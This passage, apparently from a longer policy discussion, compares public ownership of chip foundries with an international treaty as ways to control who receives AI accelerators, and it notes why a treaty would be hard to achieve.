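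Public ownership would transfer decisions about who gets chips to the government. A government that owned a controlling share of a foundry could appoint its managers and tell them whom to serve, including universities or smaller countries that cannot outbid NVIDIA. It could also favour its own military and deny chips to rivals. A government that bought only a chip plant would still depend on private packagers and memory makers, so it would have to control several stages of production to decide who received finished accelerators.

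A treaty could limit what producers and their governments may do, for example by capping production or reserving a share of chips for each member. Of these changes, only a treaty would make a shared ledger especially useful, since every member would want to check the others' figures. It would also be the hardest to achieve. The United States and China would both have to accept limits, and governments would need a way to bind Taiwan, which most of them do not recognise as a state. Each government would then have to make the companies under its jurisdiction comply.
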